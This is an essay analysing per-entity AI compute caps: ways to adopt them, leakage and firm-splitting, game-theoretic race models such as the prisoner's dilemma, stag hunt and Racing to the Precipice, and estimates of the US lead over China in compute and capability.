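# Unilateral and Reciprocal Adoption of Per-Entity Compute Caps

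## What a per-entity compute cap is and the ways to adopt one

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A per-entity compute cap limits how much of it one company, one group of companies under common control, or one country may hold or use. Some people are interested in caps because they think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and they want to slow it down. Others dislike so few entities having so much computing power. Both groups face the problem that a company or country that accepts a cap while its rivals do not may only help those rivals get ahead.

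Regulators are interested in compute because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. Chips are easier to monitor and control because a large cluster draws enough power for outsiders to notice, sellers can refuse customers, inspectors can count the chips, and only a handful of firms can make the best ones.

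The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures work done, much as kilowatt-hours do for electricity. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware can do it. Time connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would take a little under four months to perform 10²⁷ operations.

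*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) defines two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations an actor may perform in a given period, for example to 10²¹ a month. A hardware cap limits the chips an actor may own and use. Barnett also examined how far such caps would hold back research. Of 36 innovations behind two well-documented open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. That count leaves out failed experiments and the unpublished work of closed laboratories, so real research programmes probably use more. Still, by an estimate Barnett cites, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that pace held for three years, a developer under a constant cap could do what had once taken 27 times as much compute.

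### Whose compute, and how much

Whether a cap applies to chips held or to compute used matters a good deal, because some of the biggest developers use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while its laboratory Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million at the end of 2025. A cap of 2 million H100-equivalents on chips held would therefore limit Google but not OpenAI.

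If the cap were 1 million and applied to use, Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 would put OpenAI (1.74 million), Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Anthropic (1.19 million) over it and SpaceXAI (615,000) under it. The estimate for Meta's laboratory is 996,000, with a plausible range from 606,000 to 1.6 million, so nobody outside Meta could tell whether it complied. The rule would also need to specify whether rented chips count against the company that owns them or the company that rents them, since SpaceX leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

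The cap can be an absolute amount or a share of the world total. A share requires a choice of how to measure that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million in operation. OpenAI's use comes to 9% of the first figure and 11% of the second, so whether it violated a 10% cap would depend on which total the law used.

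The two versions also diverge over time. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In an industry growing that fast, a fixed cap becomes more restrictive every year, whereas a share cap lets all companies grow as long as they grow at similar rates. A share cap therefore suits people who worry about concentration. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A share cap does very little for people who want to slow AI development.

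With countries as the entities, the starting positions are even further apart. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million are attributable to China. An equal ceiling of 5 million per country would force the United States to give up most of what it has, and would leave China room to quadruple. (The country allocations that have figured in US export rules are a different thing again, since there one country sets limits for others.)

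### Companies or models

Much of the existing and proposed law on advanced AI regulates individual models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating developers instead. Part of their case rests on two models that OpenAI released in September 2024. An early version of o1 owed much of its improvement to the compute it spent thinking about each question. The far smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

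Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training compute is getting harder to count. It is unclear, for example, whether the total should include compute used to generate training data with AI models, or compute used in a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. They add that some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not tied to a particular model. They would therefore apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development, for example $1 billion, or a set amount on compute. They leave open what the rules would require, which could range from simple disclosure to licences and constant inspections like those in the nuclear industry. They do not propose a cap, and neither does Bridgewater's Greg Jensen, who wants the largest holders of AI compute to be regulated like systemically important banks.

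The argument applies to caps up to a point. Limiting a company's total compute doesn't require sorting operations by model, so it mostly avoids the questions about synthetic data and failed runs, but it raises new ones about who controls which chips. A company under a cap could also still put its whole allowance into one dangerous model, which a limit on training runs would prevent.

### Proposals that come close

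The term "compute cap" usually does not mean a limit per owner. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, for instance, uses it to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold, whoever the developer is.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute uses them in a similar way in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre wants hard legal limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which a system runs. The second figure corresponds very roughly to 100,000 H100s, so a company with OpenAI's fleet could run about 17 such systems at once without exceeding the limit. But a company could not avoid the limit on total compute by moving work to a subsidiary, because the definitions in the essay's *Appendixes* count every computation that could have affected an output, regardless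 of ownership. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), the small model's total includes the large model's training. Someone would have to do this counting, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think is very difficult.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to a limit per owner. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They set the number low deliberately because, they argue, nobody knows how large a data centre can safely be, and a limit that is too loose kills everyone, while one that is too tight frustrates a few interesting projects. The argument relies on their view of the danger, which many people do not accept. The limit covers only unmonitored chips, so it leaves open how many a company might hold under monitoring.

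Two proposals from 2026 would limit how AI companies use their compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly proposes a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies put into internal research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. Applied to each company separately, this would be a per-entity cap on one kind of use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests regulating shares of compute instead. Each company would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that 5% would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, but it would quadruple if the company's fleet did, because the proposal limits the research share and not total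 compute.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the limit as a penalty for companies that refuse government oversight. Only companies that accept oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

As far as the public record shows, no jurisdiction has enacted a hard cap on its own developers. The compute thresholds in law trigger duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports, but President Trump has since revoked it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI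 governance* describes the order as the first living example of a compute threshold. Even the unenacted bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines what it would ban by capability and names no amount of compute.

### Four ways to adopt a cap

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B have three developers each, and a proposed cap would limit each developer to using 250,000 H100-equivalents of compute.

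| Developer | Compute now | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| A2 | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| A3 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| **Country A** | **1,000,000** | **700,000** |
| B1 | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| B2 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| B3 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Country B** | **600,000** | **550,000** |

A *unilateral* cap is one that an actor accepts whatever its rivals do. If A caps its developers and B does nothing, A still has more total compute (700,000 against 600,000), but B1 becomes the world's largest developer. A single company can also cap itself. If only A1 does so, it falls behind both A2 at home and B1 abroad. Whether either move is foolish depends on how much each side values being ahead and how much it fears the technology.

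With a *conditional* commitment, A promises to impose the cap if B imposes a comparable one. Neither gives up any chips until B acts. The weakness is that "comparable" is open to interpretation, so B may offer a cap of 300,000 chips, which wouldn't require it to give up any. An actor can also impose a limit first and keep it only if others follow. In the example plan in Keep the Future Human's appendixes, the United States first asks companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, then urges other countries to follow and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. This plan pauses large training runs rather than capping each entity's compute, but the same structure would work for a cap.

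A *participation threshold* lets actors sign up one at a time without binding the early signers until enough others have joined. Say the cap binds nobody until developers with 75% of the six firms' compute have signed. A's three developers hold 62.5% of the compute, so their signatures alone have no effect. If B1 also signs, the total reaches 81% and the cap binds all four. B2 and B3 remain outside. A holdout like these may want to profit from the others' restraint, or it may be waiting for better terms.

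A *reciprocal* cap is one that each party accepts in exchange for the others accepting it, typically by treaty. A and B sign, and each passes a law capping its own three developers. They are likely to argue about fairness, because the same cap requires A to give up 300,000 H100-equivalents and B only 50,000. A might prefer that both countries cut by a quarter, which would keep its lead in proportion, but B will see no reason to make that lead permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, though the treaty chiefly restricts the size of training runs and the number of chips outside monitored sites.

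### Leakage, splitting and new entrants

Leakage is the movement of chips, staff, customers or research from capped actors to uncapped ones. When A caps itself alone, A1 and A2 have 300,000 H100-equivalents to spare. If B's developers buy or rent them all, B rises to 900,000 and the world total returns to its original level. Researchers who want to work on the largest models may also move to B, and so may customers. Keep the Future Human argues that companies can usually get around a local ban by moving, and concludes that the most dangerous kinds of development need an agreement between countries.

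How much compute leaks from capped companies depends on what the cap counts. If the cap limits how many chips a company may hold, the company has to get rid of the rest. Under a cap on research compute, it can keep its chips and earn money by using them to serve customers, which is part of the appeal of the AI Futures Project's scheme.

A per-entity cap may not limit total compute, even if every existing developer obeys it. In the example, the six developers under the cap use 1.25 million H100-equivalents, but B2, B3 and A3 all have room to grow, and the ceiling for six firms is 1.5 million. Each additional firm raises that ceiling by 250,000. The easiest way to add a firm is to split an existing one. A1 could become two companies with 250,000 each and give up no compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the same trick as a way of staying under a spending trigger. They are not very worried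 by it, because banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and a sham split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. That seems right for sham splits, but no test of common control will catch engineers who leave A1, find new investors and start an independent company. The cap on A1 gives them both a reason to leave and a supply of spare chips.

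A per-firm cap can still limit the largest single project, provided the firms do not pool their chips. Limiting total compute requires fixing the number of firms, capping the country's compute, or restricting the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories. Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production, and none of the categories is a per-company allowance.

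## The collective-action problem as a game

Whether a cap only helps an actor's rivals depends on what the rivals do next and on what everyone involved wants. Game theory offers a simple way to set this out. Take two rivals, A and B, which could be countries or companies. Each either caps its AI compute or races, and each must choose without knowing the other's choice. A's payoffs are:

| | B caps | B races |
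|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | a | s |
| **A races** | t | b |

B's payoffs mirror A's, so each side gets *a* if both cap and *b* if both race. A lone racer gets *t* (for "temptation") and a lone capper gets *s* (for "sucker"). Much of the argument about caps depends on the order of these four numbers.

If t > a > b > s, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever its rival does, since t > a and b > s. Both therefore race and get b, although both would prefer a. If A alone adopts a cap, its payoff falls from b to s. A reciprocal cap raises both payoffs from b to a, but each side could still gain t − a by cheating, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than that gain.

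If a > t > b > s, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each side now does best by matching the other's choice, so both capping and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. A unilateral cap is still a mistake if the rival will race regardless, but it may convince a nervous rival to cap as well. A reciprocal cap needs no penalties once each side believes the other will keep to it.

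If t > a > s > b, the game is chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The worst outcome is that both race, so a unilateral cap is the best reply to a rival who is certain to race. But the rival knows this too, so each side has a reason to look as committed to racing as it can. A reciprocal cap is as tempting to break as in the prisoner's dilemma and harder to enforce, because a side that responds to cheating by racing makes itself worse off.

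*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These are reasonable defaults, but people disagree about whether a real AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Getting the payoffs from the risk of disaster

Suppose winning the race alone is worth 10, sharing the lead is worth 5, losing is worth 2, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. Each payoff is then the value of the outcome times the chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is 5% when both cap, a is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. The other payoffs depend on how much racing adds to the risk:

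| Risk if both cap / one races / both race | a | t | b | s | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 20% / 30% | 4.75 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% / 55% / 60% | 4.75 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.9 | Stag hunt |
| 5% / 20% / 90% | 4.75 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Chicken |

Which game the two sides are playing depends on two comparisons. Racing against a capped rival is the better choice if the risk with one racer is below 52.5%. Joining a rival who is already racing is better if the second racer adds little enough risk. For example, if the risk is 20% with one racer, it must stay below 68% with two. When both comparisons favour capping, as they do when the risks with zero, one and two racers are 5%, 55% and 90%, each side should cap whatever the other does. Game theorists call this harmony, and it is the only case in which a self-interested side should cap unilaterally without having to guess what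 its rival will do.

The values of the outcomes matter as much as the risks. A score of 0 for catastrophe is mild when losing the race scores 2. If catastrophe scores −40 instead and the first row's risks stay the same, a becomes 2.75, t becomes 0, s becomes −6.4 and b becomes −8.5, so capping is now best in every case. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a unilateral cap is foolish, because only one of them thinks losing to a rival is nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

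The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* boils this down to one ratio. It assumes that nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds

W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is, both measured against nobody building it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover comes at 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, it comes at 1%. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't enter the formula at all, which is surprising given how much of the public argument is about losing to China. The reason is that the formula compares racing with capping against a rival who caps, and nobody loses to a rival who caps. Fear of losing still makes it harder to trust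 that the rival will.

A commenter on the post objected that D need not be so much larger than W. People who expect superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, and those in power rarely weigh everyone's welfare equally. The few people making the decision could therefore put the ratio of D to W close to one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a stag hunt, but with a different argument. They start from the premise of race advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war, and whoever ran it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that cares mainly about its survival should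 then prefer that nobody builds it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and dispute its payoffs, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the assumption that states want security. They state this assumption openly, since their opponents usually present racing as defensive. But a government that wanted dominance would put a higher value on t, and their argument wouldn't persuade it.

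They also claim that verification need not be perfect in a stag hunt, but how reliable it must be depends on the payoffs. A side should cap if its confidence that the other will cap exceeds (b − s) / (a − t + b − s). This threshold is 81% for the stag hunt in the table, which is a lot of trust to expect between the United States and China. If the risks were 5%, 70% and 75%, it would be only 27%.

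Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, model two countries that either develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. (Neither option is a compute cap, though a cap would be one way to hold a country to the slower pace.) The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

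(0.5 − x) × (first-mover payoff − second-mover payoff) > c

where x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates, and c is the cost that acceleration imposes on both. With payoffs of 10 and 2 and x at 0.2, the left side is 2.4. A shared cost above that gives a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game.

Chicken never arises in their model under realistic values because c is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once one country has accelerated, the other does no further harm by joining in, so it has no reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. It matters for caps because it rules out the possibility that one side's restraint could make a dangerous race less dangerous.

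### Racing to the Precipice

The games so far treat the risks as inputs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the risk results from each team's choice of how careful to be. Most later work starts from this model, which does not include a cap.

In this model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's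 success is as bad as a disaster.

Say that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e, so the gain is ε × safety × e / μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins anyway, which is ε/n, since each team wins with probability 1/n. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

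safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
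| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk falls when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer teams. With private information, adding teams can reduce risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. But in a comparison of two teams with five at enmity e = 0.5, the larger field is safer only once the risk is down to about 5%.

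Surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the overall risk. Teams that know nothing choose a safety level for the average situation. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by skimping on safety. When everything is public, a leader far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a rival just behind cannot, and close races are common enough to make the overall risk higher than when teams know nothing.

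μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks, and a per-entity cap that gave every developer the same compute would shrink the differences in capability. Two bitter enemies who know each other's capability face a 67% risk at μ = 1 and an 83% risk at μ = 0.5. The model leaves out the main reason for wanting a cap, which is that systems built with less compute may be less dangerous, so on its own it is not an argument against caps. But it suggests that a cap could increase the risk if it equalizes developers' capabilities without slowing development.

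### Luck, laggards and private risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a parameter m, which sets how decisive a lead is. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead of its rival's wins 60% of the time when m = 2 and 98% of the time when m = 20. The paper partly reverses the earlier result, finding that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, while states that learn they are close have more, and the first effect is larger when luck matters a lot.

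Any cap that outsiders can check requires developers to reveal how much compute they have. This disclosure can itself be dangerous under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, but it usually helps under those of Emery-Xu and colleagues. I think Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumptions fit AI research better, although a lead that compounds through recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) could make the race very decisive near the end.

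Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will take the risk, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. The effect of a unilateral cap therefore depends on how close it brings the rival. A very hostile rival that was far behind may start cutting corners on safety if the cap brings it fairly close, but may stop if the cap lets it draw level.

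*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors, models development over many rounds and changes who bears the risk. Careful developers spend resources on precautions and move more slowly, and only developers who skip the precautions face the danger. This assumption fits a scandal or a failed product better than a catastrophe. It also means that restraint protects careful developers completely, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the winner's disaster harms everyone, including careful losers.

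In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han's group divides each round's market between developers in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careful developers earn 1 each, and two careless ones earn 2 each. A careless developer facing a careful one earns 2.4 and leaves it 0.6. These are the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Within a single round, they form a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides prefer mutual carelessness to mutual care, so neither wants a reciprocal cap.

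The dilemma comes from the risk that builds up over the race. Two developers who are always careful can each expect a total of 59, while two who are always careless can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Care is therefore better for both only if the chance of ruin exceeds about 13%. Below that, they would be right to reject a cap. The experiment's main finding, as the paper's title states, is that falling behind drives unsafe development. This agrees with what Stafford and colleagues say about laggards, at least when the stakes are far smaller than a government's.

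### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging state that each choose between racing and pausing. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The paper models a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a compute cap, but a state that pauses can still win, only less often. Pausing therefore resembles slower and safer development, which fits a cap better than a ban.

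For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas give a race if C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be sure that sprinting would win.

If the leader instead has a 90% chance of winning when both do the same thing, it pauses once C passes 1, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.7, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. Between those values, the leader pauses alone and the laggard takes advantage, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Critics of unilateral caps fear this outcome, but the leader is acting in its own interest here because it prefers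 a smaller chance of winning to a larger chance of catastrophe. How large real leads are and how quickly a cap would use them up are empirical questions, which the next section takes up.

The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Those researchers estimated the danger from advanced AI as a whole, but the games depend on the difference between the danger with a cap and the danger without one, which nobody has measured.

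### Playing more than once

AI rivals choose repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose both sides cap until someone races, after which both race forever. If the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first table apply every round, a side that breaks the cap gains 3.25 once and then loses 1.25 in every later round. Capping is worth it if the chance of each further round is at least 3.25 / 4.5, or about 72%.

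That reasoning fails if the race can end, because a side that wins outright during its first round of cheating has nothing to fear from the second. Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, can arrive by chance in any round and end the game. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI looks unlikely in the near future and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It gets harder as AGI appears closer, so two rivals who agree about the risk may become unable to restrain each other at about the time they most need to.

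*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of a race over time. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate below full speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does, which a firm could do with or without a cap on its compute.

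The result depends on the constant disaster rate used to represent the risk that racing creates. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as much as its rival's progress lowers them, the cutoffs for this rate are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, pacing cannot last, because either firm can do better by racing whatever its rival does. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 1, a race in which both firms always develop at full speed is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down temporarily even if its rival never did.

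The middle range is the most instructive for unilateral restraint. In one example the rate is 0.9, so both firms would be better off pacing. The leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. Even that small loss means a leader that expects such a rival won't slow down. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would be more profitable than racing.

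Secrecy makes this worse. In the middle range, if firms see a rival's progress only after a delay, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. But the firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

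### More players, divided governments and disagreement about the risk

Nearly all of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fairly represents the race between the United States and China, but grants that companies and smaller states may belong in the model. Adding them usually makes restraint harder. If ten developers each add three percentage points to the risk of disaster, one that caps itself makes the whole sacrifice but removes only three points, and most of the benefit goes to others. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover all countries, because otherwise the less cautious ones will continue. The section on participation thresholds considers whether a smaller coalition could be enough.

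Treating a country as one player leaves out the game played inside it. When country A in the earlier example caps its three developers, the cap is unilateral towards B but reciprocal among A1, A2 and A3. Each of the three might refuse to cap itself and still welcome a law that binds them all. A national cap can therefore make sense for reasons largely unrelated to the foreign rival, though it still needs domestic political support. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of US presidential elections, which rewards short-term decisions that may run against the country's long-term interest. Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power also applies within a country. If winning would let a small group dominate its own country, t may be very high for that group and low for most other citizens.

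The least realistic assumption may be that both sides see the same risks. Suppose A believes the stag hunt figures (5%, 55% and 60%) and B believes the prisoner's dilemma figures (5%, 20% and 30%). B races whatever A does. Knowing this, A races too, even if A is right about the danger. If A believes the chicken figures, A caps alone and B gets the 8 it hoped for.

Convincing one side that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to produce a reciprocal cap, and can leave that side worse off than its rival. Governments also have a reason to hide their fears, because a side that admits it fears a race invites the other to start one. Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to share information until each sees the risk and knows that the other sees it too. Roussel and colleagues think governments are already coming to accept the risk, and cite statements by researchers, opinion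 polls, international summits and President Biden's executive order. That order has since been revoked, which shows how quickly one side's official view of the risk can change.

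## Whether a country that caps itself loses its lead

The usual objection to a unilateral cap is that it cedes ground to rivals. People who raise it mostly have the United States and China in mind, and their argument has four premises:

1. The US lead in AI depends on its lead in compute.
2. A cap would reduce the compute that produces the lead.
3. China would keep its present pace while the United States slowed down.
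4. Falling behind China would be worse than the dangers the cap prevents.

If all four are true, the United States should not cap itself. No country has tried a per-entity compute cap, so the evidence comes from estimates of the U.S. lead, the effects of chip export controls, and proposals to limit AI research.

### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has many times as much AI compute as China. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026), Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They added up each country's AI chips, weighted by performance. Some of the inputs are very rough. For example, the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research group SemiAnalysis thought it could make about 800,000. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang gave a ratio of about 7 to 1 in the Hoover Institution's *America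 and China*.

For each of two US policies, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent US compute through US cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
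| Strictly control chips and rented compute | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks the likeliest outcome is a muddle between the two.

The lead in capability is only a few months. Analysts usually measure it by taking the best Chinese model and finding the date when an American model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models, which anybody can download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The estimate depends partly on the date it is made, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days.

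The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, finds longer gaps. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Some of CAISI's tests are secret, which makes them harder for developers to train for than public ones. On a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

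Estimates of how far even a single model trails the US frontier depend on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's broader index, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The gap was larger still in hacking, where Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

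China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure is hard to convert into time, because the last few points on a test can take months to gain. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at two to nine months. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 was seven months, with a range of four to 14. All of these figures compare released models, and laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

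### How much of the lead a cap would cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. If every further factor of ten is worth the same, then

lead = 12 to 24 months × log₁₀(compute ratio)

A compute ratio of 7 to 1 should put the United States 10 to 20 months ahead of China, and a ratio of 12 to 1 should put it 13 to 26 months ahead. The measured lead is much shorter. Chinese developers copy American methods and train on the outputs of American models, some of them rent American chips in other countries, and most American compute is outside the frontier laboratories. More compute probably helps the United States stay ahead, but the compute ratio alone does not determine the lead.

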